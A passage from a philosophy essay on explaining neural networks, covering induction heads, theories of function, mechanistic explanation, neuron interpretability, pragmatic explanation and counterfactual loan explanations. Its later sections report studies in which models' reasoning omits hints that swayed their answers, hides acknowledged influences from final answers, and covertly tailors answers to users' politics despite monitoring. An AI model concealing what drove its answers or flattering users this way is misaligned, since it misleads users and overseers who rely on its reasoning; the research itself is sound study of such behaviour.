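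### How an induction head copies

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which compute their own attention weights in parallel. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic described a kind they named the induction head. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, this head finds the token that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

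Take the text "Ada Quill wrote to Ada", and suppose each word is one token. The model has never met this name, but it can still predict "Quill" as the next word:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Quill" now carries the information that it comes after "Ada".
2. At the final "Ada", the induction head compares the current token with these records and gives each position a score.
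3. The head turns the scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
4. It passes on the token at the position with the most attention, which raises the probability of "Quill".

If a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0, "Quill" gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4), or 93 per cent of the attention:

| Token | Record of the token before | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
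| Ada | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| Quill | Ada | 4 | 0.93 |
| wrote | Quill | 0 | 0.02 |
| to | wrote | 0 | 0.02 |
| Ada | to | 0 | 0.02 |

This is a good example of the analysis Cummins had in mind. The capacity to continue a repeated phrase breaks down into recording, matching and copying, each simpler than the whole, and we can say which head does each. Copying is the induction head's role function relative to that capacity.

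But the same head can also help a model get stuck repeating itself. If the model has already written a sentence twice, copying what came next makes a third repetition more likely. On Cummins's account, if we want to explain this tendency to repeat, promoting repetition is as much a function of the head as completing "Ada Quill". A selected-effect theorist would treat it as a side effect, like the heart's noise, but only if training can select parts for what they do.

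### Can training give a part a function?

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a kind of artificial selection. On this view, the function of a set of weights is its role in reducing the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the actual text. Goldstein and Levinstein say training differs crucially from natural selection because mutations are random, while a training program changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

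We can see what this difference amounts to with a single number, c, for how strongly a head copies. Suppose the head gives the token that followed last time a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶜ),

and that in a share r of cases the same token really does follow again. The average loss is −r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to c is p − r. At first c is 0, so p is 0.5. If r is 0.8, the slope is −0.3, and training raises c until p reaches 0.8, when c is about 1.39. If r were 0.5, c would stay at 0, and if r were 0.2, training would make c negative and the head would suppress repetition.

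So the head copies as strongly as it does because copying predicts the text. This seems to meet the requirement of a selected-effect theory that a part be the way it is because of one of its effects. But the head did not copy at all when c was 0, so training cannot have favoured it then for copying it had already done. The first adjustment depended on what a little copying would do. Natural selection has no equivalent, because a mutation has to occur before it can help an organism.

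I don't think

 this difference is fatal. Once the head copies, training keeps c where it is, because moving it either way would raise the loss. Selected-effect theorists already allow functions to come from processes that stabilize a trait, such as learning from feedback, so they can base the head's function on how training maintains it rather than on how it began.

Real induction heads fit this account fairly well. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form during a short period early in training, when the models also suddenly get better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. One-layer models, which cannot pass a record from one head to another, did not show this improvement until the researchers changed the design so that one layer could do both steps.

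It is harder to say exactly what training selected. An induction head cannot find "Quill" unless another head has recorded what came before each token, so perhaps training selected the two together. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started from the idea that circuits are "units of selection" in training, but came to see the main problem as deciding where one circuit ends and another begins. The idea leads to very different predictions depending on where those boundaries are drawn. Biologists also argue about units of selection, but they can usually identify the boundaries of an individual animal.

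Many selected-effect theorists say that a part's function is whatever selection has recently kept it for. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any dinosaur flew, so by this rule their function could later change to flight. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that finetuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, reuses functions that neurons acquired earlier. By the same rule, a brief round of finetuning could change what a neuron is for while hardly changing its weights.

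Some philosophers also use the function a part was selected for to determine what it represents. On this view, if activity in the brains of ancestral frogs helped them by carrying information about flies, the same activity in today's frogs represents flies. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects to extending this theory to language models, because its credibility comes from its application to animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects a language model for producing adequate language. The objection hardly affects induction heads, because the tokens they copy are in the text. It matters more for a unit that supposedly represents grapefruits and not just the word "grapefruit".

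### Functions from people's purposes

Corkscrews have a function because somebody designed them to open bottles. Likewise, the first two hidden units of the small four-input network have the function of comparing the first pair of inputs because the network's designers chose the weights for that purpose. But nobody designed the induction heads in a language model. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that the parts of opaque networks don't get functions from their designers' intentions, because the designers lack the necessary beliefs about what the parts do.

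*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), by contrast, argues that it is wrong to call networks black boxes, because people designed them and so we know how they are built and what they are for. Engineers do know the arithmetic and what the network as a whole is for. But an engineer who knows that a model is for translating French still doesn't know what any particular head contributes to the translation, which is the knowledge Hurshman says is missing.

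*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, accepts that engineers don't know about the parts but denies that this matters. An AI system has the deployment function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained to predict the next token. A part's deployment function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

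The abstract's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know these structures existed. On the proposed account, the minerals still had the function of forming them, because this is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

The example is good evidence that a part can serve people's purposes without their knowing how, but it is less good at separating deployment functions from selected ones. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because their harbours lasted, the minerals were there partly because of their effects, so a selected-effect theorist could also use the example. A better test would be a batch that happened to contain the right minerals and that somebody mixed only once. Those minerals would have a deployment function from the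 first day but no history of selection.

The main argument for deployment functions is that interpretability researchers usually want to predict or fix failures in a model's present use, and what training rewarded may not matter for that. But the definition counts the purposes of designers, deployers and users, and these can conflict. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, and one part of the model makes it refuse. The part contributes to what the company wants but obstructs what the criminal wants, so we need a rule about whose purposes count before we can say whether it is working properly.

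### When a head stops copying

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to rewrite medical notes without patients' names. A note mentions Ada Quill at the top and later just "Ada". The induction head makes the model more likely to write "Quill" after the second "Ada", so the surname sometimes appears in the rewritten note. Then a corrupted file sets the head's output to zero. The head stops copying, and fewer surnames appear in the rewritten notes. Is the head malfunctioning?

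| Account | While the head copies surnames | After it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Role | it contributes to continuing names, and to the leaks | it no longer contributes to either |
| Selected-effect | it does what training selected it for | it malfunctions |
| Deployment | copying surnames is not its function here | it does not malfunction by failing to copy them |

If the hospital gave the same model a different task, such as filling in forms with patients' full names, the deployment theorist's verdict would change, and the damaged head would count as malfunctioning, although nothing inside the model had changed. This sounds odd if we think of functions as belonging to the head, but we talk about tools in the same way when we call a blunt knife defective in a kitchen but fine as a stage prop.

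The case is more complicated if the head also copies drug names, which the hospital wants the model to repeat correctly. Copying drug names is then the head's deployment function, while copying patients' names is not, although the head does both by the same three steps. The corrupted file has damaged that function as well as stopping the unwanted copying of patients' names. An engineer told only that the head "copies earlier text" would not know whether to repair it.

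The system also failed in a way that was not the failure of any part. It was supposed to hide surnames but leaked them while the head was working properly, and no part had the job of removing them. A car built without brakes likewise cannot stop, though nothing in it is broken. The engineer would therefore waste her time looking for a malfunctioning part. She needs to know the head's role to prevent the leaks, and she needs the model's training history to find out why a model that is supposed to hide names has a part that copies them.

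### Is a functional explanation a sketch of a mechanism?

Cummins's account leaves open how much we have to say about the structures that perform the functions. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published a paper that helped start the movement now called the new mechanism. On their view, biologists explain something by describing entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce it. To explain circulation, for example, biologists describe the heart's chambers and valves, what each does, and in what order.

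Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, a mechanistic explanation that leaves out some of the structure. Saying that a system matches the current word against earlier ones implies that something in the system does the matching. Until we find it, we have only a how-possibly explanation. A program could continue "Ada" with "Quill" by searching backwards through the text, or by keeping a list of every pair of neighbouring words it has seen. The statement "it finds the earlier occurrence and copies what followed" fits both programs as well as the induction head. Describing the two heads and what passes between them rules out the other two programs.

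Daniel Weiskopf defends the autonomy of functional explanation. Psychologists have models of how people recognize objects or sort things into categories, and the components of these models need not correspond to separate parts of the brain. One component may be spread over many regions that also do other things. Weiskopf thinks such a model can still explain, because it captures real causal structure and we can use it to work out what would happen under different conditions. If he is right, a functional explanation is not defective for leaving out the parts of the brain involved, though finding them gives us a further explanation.

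Neural networks seem to provide the kind of case Weiskopf describes. In the network that Geiger and colleagues trained to compare two pairs, no set of units matched the algorithm's variables, although rotating the activations revealed them. A mechanist could reply that a direction in a layer's activations is also a part. This reply needs an independent standard for what counts as a part, because with enough freedom in choosing directions, researchers have also found apparent variables that the model does not use. Without such a standard, every functional analysis that fits the data would automatically come with a mechanism.

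The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Cummins required the second stage, showing what structures have the simpler capacities, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some discussions cover only one of the two stages. Mechanists, in turn, don't have to describe the transistors. Piccinini holds that a computation can be the same in different materials, so an induction head remains the same part when the model runs on another computer.

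Several philosophers have applied the mechanists' approach to neural networks. Kästner and Crook want researchers to coordinate the discovery strategies of the life sciences to learn how a trained system is organized as a whole. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), Marcin Rabiza describes three steps: decomposing a network's behaviour, localizing the parts responsible, and recomposing them. For "Ada Quill", we decompose copying into its steps, find the heads that carry them out, and check that together they produce the behaviour. Researchers can easily neglect this last check. A language model may have many induction heads and others that discourage repetition, so we can describe one head correctly without knowing how much of the model's copying it accounts for.

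Iwan Williams and colleagues discuss how to divide a network into parts as one of several open problems in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). Philosophers of biology have long held that what counts as a part of a mechanism depends on what the mechanism does. The heart's valves are parts of the mechanism that circulates blood, but its colour is not. This means we can't list a network's parts in advance and use that one list to explain everything the network does. We can still ask which units are a good place to start.

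### Are neurons the right parts?

Single neurons are the obvious candidates for parts with clear functions. In a transformer, "neurons" usually means the hidden units in the feedforward layers between the attention layers. In 2023, Anthropic researchers decided against using them because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder before they can find parts with clear functions.

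In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, calls the argument a working hypothesis. A neuron's poles are the positive and negative sides of its activation. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, though it used an older model and weaker tools.

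These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or three depends partly on how weak an activation we count. Cammarata therefore cares less about the score than about why things come to share a neuron. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination looks arbitrary in the finished model but makes sense once we know how it developed. This counts against the claim that interpretability researchers have little use for history, although knowing how a neuron developed is not enough to know what training selected it for.

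According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's do not directly conflict, since a person could know the main job of most parts of an engine and still understand very little about how it runs.

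A more basic problem with asking what a neuron responds to is that the answer may not tell us what the neuron is for. A heart's noise carries information about the heart's health, but that is not what the heart is for. To find a neuron's role function, we have to look at what it does for the rest of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, did this by examining what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active had left this out.

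Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, though it could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally have to do with that fact. Switching off a single neuron may therefore not reveal its function, just as a person can lose one kidney and stay healthy even though that kidney had a function.

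In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise describe neurons by what drives them and how later parts of the network use their output. Most neurons they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single such role or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even an inexact description of a Colorado neuron would rule out most random passages. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

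Tigges and colleagues also found that only a small share of neurons matters at any moment. The model they studied sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they zeroed all but the strongest 7.8 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this kind of measurement in 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The original 7.8 per cent excluded an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the researchers kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons, though 12 per cent would have been enough if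 they had ranked all the active neurons together.

These findings concern different questions. Shone and Dunlap, and Tigges and colleagues, give good reasons to think that many neurons have roles we can describe. The counts from inneratom-ai suggest that recomposition gets harder as models grow. Someone who correctly described all 286,000 neurons would have the materials for a mechanistic explanation of one token, but would still have to show how the neurons work together. A functional analysis in terms of a few larger steps might be easier to use, and Weiskopf would say it could explain the output without the full list.

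Anthropic's interpretability team has moved some way in this direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In the past year it has given more attention to work that could soon help with safety, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. The reasons are largely practical. For example, investigators need to find out why a model misbehaved, and they may not need a complete mechanistic explanation to account for one incident. The change therefore does not settle whether such an explanation is possible.

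## Is an explanation whatever satisfies the person who asked?

A correct list of 286,000 neurons would not satisfy most people who wanted to know why a language model produced a word. Whether the list explains anything depends on what they asked, according to a pragmatic theory, or on whether they come to understand, according to a psychological one. Both theories need a way to rule out accounts that satisfy the listener but are wrong. This matters for language models because they can write a fluent reason for almost any answer.

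### A question with three parts

In *Pragmatics of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. Each question has a topic P, the fact to be explained; a contrast class X, which contains P and the alternatives the questioner has in mind; and a relevance relation R, which determines what sort of reason counts as an answer. The answer has the form "P, rather than the other members of X, because A".

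The loan applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 5, in tens of thousands of dollars. The network scored her 20, and the bank requires 25. Suppose the bank also offers a smaller loan to anyone who scores at least 18 and has an account there. If she asks why the bank refused her rather than approving the loan, the answer is that her score was too low. If she asks why it refused her rather than offering the smaller loan, the answer is that she has no account, since her score was high enough for that loan.

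She may also compare herself with other people. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) credits Germund Hesslow with the idea that the comparison determines which causes are relevant. If she compares herself with a neighbour who got the loan with the same debt but an income of 5, the relevant difference is income, whereas if the neighbour got it with the same income but a debt of 3, the relevant difference is debt.

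Even with the contrast fixed, she might be asking which facts in her application led to the refusal, or what the bank hopes to achieve by requiring 25 points. The relevance relation distinguishes these requests. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) discusses an example from N. R. Hanson that van Fraassen used to argue that explanations have no common core. After a fatal road accident, a doctor cites bleeding, a lawyer cites the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder cites a faulty brake, and a town planner cites the tall shrubs at the bend.

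Van Fraassen also used context to answer the flagpole problem. In his story, a guest learns that his host built a tower on the spot where he had killed a maid he loved, and made it tall enough for its shadow to reach the terrace where he had first declared his love. Van Fraassen suggests that in this context the shadow's length does explain the tower's height. A causal theorist can reply that the host's wish for a long shadow explains the height, and that the wish came before both the tower and its shadow.

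### Does anything count as an answer?

Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that the theory puts no limits on the relevance relation, R. If we define R so that it holds between rain in Lisbon and the bank's refusal, the rain is relevant by definition, and "because it rained in Lisbon" has the form of an explanation. Astrology is a less artificial case. If R is the influence of the stars, the positions of the planets at a president's birth can explain why he died on one day rather than another.

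Van Fraassen has standards for comparing answers. A good answer should be likely to be true, should favour the topic over its alternatives, and should not become irrelevant once we know a better answer. But the objection is about what counts as an answer at all. Salmon and Kitcher argue that without constraints on the relevance relation R, anything can count as an answer, and that adding constraints brings back the traditional problems about laws and causes.

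Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, replies that the objection misunderstands the role of context, and *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993) also argues that the two critics misread van Fraassen. A defender can say that a questioner takes the relevance relation from the knowledge of her time rather than inventing it, and that in a modern bank this knowledge does not include astrology. This explains why nobody at the bank would offer the rain as an answer, but not what would be wrong with that answer in a community that believed in it.

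*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* offers a better repair by defining relevance through interventions. The rain is irrelevant because changing the weather in Lisbon would not change the refusal. The applicant still chooses the question, but she can't choose which factors affect the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* makes the related point that much of the apparent dependence on context disappears once we state the contrast class explicitly. A pragmatic theory repaired in this way no longer competes with Woodward's but adds to it an account of which causal question somebody is asking.

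### Fitting an explanation to the listener's beliefs

Some computer scientists define explanation by its effect on the listener. *In Terms of Explainability* calls it information that contributes to somebody's understanding, given a context and a goal (*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) treats explaining as a two-way process that continues until the need is met). *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) uses a formal version. A listener has a model M of how a system behaves and a set of beliefs B about the situation, and cannot account for some event T. An explanation is a further piece of information X such that

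M together with B and X justifies T.

A false answer can fit a person's beliefs better than a true one. Suppose the applicant believes that the bank lends to everyone with an income of at least 4 unless they have missed a payment, so the refusal puzzles her. If the bank tells her that she missed a payment, the refusal follows from her beliefs and she is no longer puzzled, although she has never missed one. If the bank tells her truthfully that she scored 20, the refusal doesn't follow until she also learns about the threshold.

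*Behavior-Driven Explainability* requires the explaining system to derive X from its own model and beliefs. This would stop the system from making up a missed payment, but X would still be false if the model were wrong. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) adapts van Fraassen's theory for AI but lacks even this protection, because its relevance relation involves no notion of truth. Van Fraassen's own why-questions, by contrast, presuppose a true answer.

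### A sense of understanding

Grimsley and colleagues cite J. D. Trout, Henk de Regt and Kareem Khalifa on psychological theories and their critics. None of the three thinks that a sense of understanding is enough.

Trout warns that the sense of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is correct. People tend to be overconfident, and once they know an outcome, they think they could have predicted it. An applicant who is told that her debt was too high may feel that this was obvious, and would have felt the same if she had been told that the reason was her income.

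De Regt distinguishes the feeling of understanding from understanding as a skill. Scientists have this skill if they can recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who understands the bank's network in this sense can see at once that extra income helps an applicant less if her debt is high. Khalifa doubts that such accounts add much to existing theories of explanation, because understanding why something happened may just mean knowing a correct explanation of it.

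*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) favours pragmatic theories but acknowledges a danger in judging explanations by their effect. If the aim is only to make more oncologists trust a program's diagnoses, one could offer them a "hypnotizing explanation". Two 2026 studies cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) are evidence of a milder version of this, since people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong.

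In Grimsley and colleagues' table, the explanans consists of "true propositions" for both pragmatic and psychological theories. Logical theories like Hempel's also require truth, and a causal theory requires that the cited cause really was one. A false account that satisfies everyone who hears it is therefore not an explanation under any of their three families of theory. Their description of psychological theories mentions only the sense of understanding, so without the word "true" in the table, such an account would count as a psychological explanation.

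### What would have changed the decision?

In a paper that Páez cites, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, such as "You would have got the loan if your income had been $10,000 higher." They wanted these to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Nobody has to describe the inside of the network. A program looks for an application x′ that would get the desired score y and is as similar as possible to the real application x. It does this by making

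λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

small, where f is the network's score, d measures how different the two applications are, and λ says how much missing the desired score counts.

The bank's network scores applications as i × (10 − d), where i is income and d here is debt. Several changes would bring our applicant's score to 25:

| Change | New income | New debt | Sum of the changes | Straight-line distance |
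|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Debt only | 4 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Both | 4.57 | 4.53 | 1.04 | 0.74 |

If we measure similarity by adding up the changes, the program's advice to her is to earn $10,000 more. If we use straight-line distance, the advice is to earn about $5,700 more and pay off about $4,700. Both pieces of advice are true of the network, but neither measure takes into account whether she can get a raise.

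Correct advice can leave out the main reason for a refusal, such as the applicant's sex. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) discusses a loan decision that depended on race, and proposes a condition under which the bank would have to reveal that a white applicant with the same income would have got the loan. More generally, it holds that people ask for an explanation when they did not expect the decision, so the answer should address that surprise. The answer must also be fair, because it can resolve the surprise and still mislead.

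American banks that refuse someone credit must send a notice giving their reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines a procedure for choosing these reasons that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed. The paper argues that judging whether such a notice is faithful requires several choices, including what to compare the applicant with, and that these choices depend on the law and the notice's purpose as well as on the form of the explanation. This is close to van Fraassen's point about contrast classes. The law can determine which question the bank has to answer, but checking whether the stated reason made a difference to the decision requires examining the network's behaviour.

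### Replacing explanation with understanding

Páez thinks researchers should give up the word "explanation" and aim for "understandable AI". This proposal does not depend on the doubtful claim that nobody can verify a network's weights. Following de Regt and others, Páez says people understand a system if they can use it successfully. A surrogate model that helps them do so need only be "true enough".

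This improves on asking people whether they feel they understand, because we can measure success. But success over a narrow range of cases can rest on a false belief. An adviser might think the bank's network approves everyone with a debt of 3 or less and refuses everyone else. If all her clients have an income of 4 and debts in whole tens of thousands, she is right every time. But her advice fails for a client with an income of 3 and a debt of 3, who scores 21.

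Páez could require success over a wider range of cases. How wide depends on the job, and some jobs require a largely accurate account of causes. An auditor who wants to know whether the network discriminates by sex succeeds only if she finds out whether sex makes a difference. For her, Páez's standard and the truth condition require the same thing. They differ for a user who only needs good advice about ordinary cases.

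### Frogger and its commentator

In 2017, Brent Harrison and colleagues built a system that gave reasons for moves in Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. According to Grimsley, the researchers recorded people playing, paused the game from time to time, and asked the players to explain aloud what they had just done. They used these remarks to train one network to comment on another's play. The commenting network turned data about the state of the game into the sort of remark a person might have made in that situation.

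The researchers called the results rationalizations, and openly gave up accuracy for speed and a human tone. Grimsley denies that rationalizations are explanations. A rationalization hides the truth behind plausible sentences, unlike an idealization such as the frictionless plane, which leaves something out to make a truth easier to see. At best, a rationalization describes a reason a player could have had for the move.

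Grimsley also objects that explaining one black box with another only adds to what needs explaining. This objection is too broad, because we can learn from a witness without knowing how her brain works, provided that what she says depends in the right way on what she saw. The Frogger commentator doesn't meet that condition. If we replaced the player with a program that moved at random, and it happened to make the same move in the same situation, the commentator would presumably give the same reason.

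People may still prefer such accounts. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared written explanations with highlighted words in a system that identifies fake reviews. Participants described the written explanations as coherent and human-like, and the highlighting as opaque and seemingly arbitrary. The paper describes a dilemma between being accountable to what happened in the system and to the people who have to judge and act. An explanation can serve both purposes, but participants' approval is evidence only about whether it serves those people.

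### Hints that models do not mention

Many language models now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. Unlike the commentator's remarks in Frogger, this text can affect what it supposedly explains, because the model computes its answer from the text as well as the question. Researchers who cut chains short or inserted mistakes found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task. Even a chain that affects the answer may leave out something else that affected it.

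In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports these figures and repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public:

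1. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with hints pointing to a wrong option. There were six kinds of hint.
3. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. This happened 10,276 times in the five kinds that added text.
4. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint as something the answer depended on.

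Reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases overall, from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
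| The question's metadata listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study, and Young suggests this is partly because the hints were more explicit. Judging the same cases a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. Some answers may also have changed because of the extra text rather than what the hint claimed, in which case the model was not at fault for failing to mention the hint.

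Young also searched for words such as "professor" in the reasoning and in the final answer that users see. About 87.5 per cent of the reasoning chains contained such words, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognized. Another possibility is that the final answers were short and nobody had asked the models to say what influenced them. A user who sees only the answer learns much less than one who can also read the reasoning.

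*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. This is stricter than the usual test, which reasoning would pass if it mentioned the user's politics once and then argued for that side throughout. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model could learn the user's political leanings from the user's message or from a tool that fetched emails and notes. The information came either as a summary or as raw material from which the model had to infer those leanings.

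All 15 models the researchers tested stated the decision less often when the information came through a tool, and also when the models had to infer it. The average difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The result is worrying for programs that act on people's behalf, since they get much of their information through tools. But the researchers measured only whether the reasoning stated a decision, not whether it caused the answer.

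### Reasons given afterwards

A user who asks a model to explain an answer it has already given gets something closer to the Frogger commentary. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the explanation comes from a separate computation that starts from the finished answer, and that nothing guarantees this computation uses the information that produced the answer. If the explanation omits that information, the computation may still have used it, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

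*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge authors' ages, then revealed the correct answers and asked the models to explain their reasoning. The models almost never blamed the text or the setup. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations and described its own bias fluently, yet in one set of trials it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence.

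Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested answers to contrastive questions. Rastogi gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short profiles of six films and asked it to choose one in answer to a question about which director died later. The model chose one and said it had rejected another because that film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the director's death to that profile, the model switched to the film it had rejected. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice, so in this case the stated reason passed the test.

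The results were mixed. In one run with three small models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not statistically significant in a run with three other models, or in one that gave the original models more options. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile contained what the model had called missing. In a pilot, asking for a reason raised the share of answers that contained a contrastive rejection from 20.8 to 72.5 per cent but hardly changed accuracy, so asking can produce reasons whether or not the model used them.

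So some of these accounts are rationalizations, but we can't say that all of them are. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits to a text would change their own decisions, and larger models were right more often. One way of prompting them made the proposed edits smaller and closer to what people would pick, but less likely to change the decision. A reader who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would therefore have preferred the prompt that made them less accurate.

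### What an unfaithful account is good for

Mayne and colleagues found that even imperfect explanations can help us predict a model's behaviour. Models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for prediction than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged access to themselves.

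Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this. They trained two models to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. One version of each model was trained to predict its own behaviour, and another to predict the other model's. The versions trained on the other model did as well as those trained on themselves. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results may be right. A model's explanation could also be informative even if the model has no access to the computation behind its answer. If the same weights make a model treat age as important whenever it discusses heart disease, age will tend to affect both its diagnosis and its explanation.

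Stated reasons are also an easy source of hypotheses, which an engineer can test by editing the prompt. If the answer stays the same, she should look further, since the real cause may not be among the stated reasons.

If a model's reasoning states a plan to please the grader, someone monitoring the model has something to investigate, but the model may also be trying to please the grader when its reasoning states no such plan. Young cites an argument by Bowen Baker and colleagues that chains of thought can remain useful for monitoring without being fully faithful. Gema and colleagues found that they helped in some cases. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer made one automatic monitor better at spotting tailored answers when the user had stated the preference, but not detectably better when the preference had come through a tool.

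Sometimes it does not matter where an answer came from. If a model writes a valid proof, a mathematician can check every line, and the theorem is true even if the model first got the answer from a hint. The proof gives us a reason to believe the theorem, but it does not explain why the model produced it. An applicant refused by a bank, however, wants to know what the network did with her application. Still, she can hold the bank to a stated reason. If the bank tells her that her debt was the only obstacle, then refuses her again after she has paid it all off, she has grounds for a complaint.

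## Can mathematics explain a network without citing causes?

Grimsley and colleagues recommended non-causal explanations because they thought nobody could intervene surgically on a network. Researchers can, so they don't have to give up causal explanations. But some questions about networks may have answers that depend on mathematics rather than causes. For example, training often leaves a network no better than guessing on one simple yes-or-no task, although some setting of its weights would solve the task perfectly.

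### Bridges and strawberries

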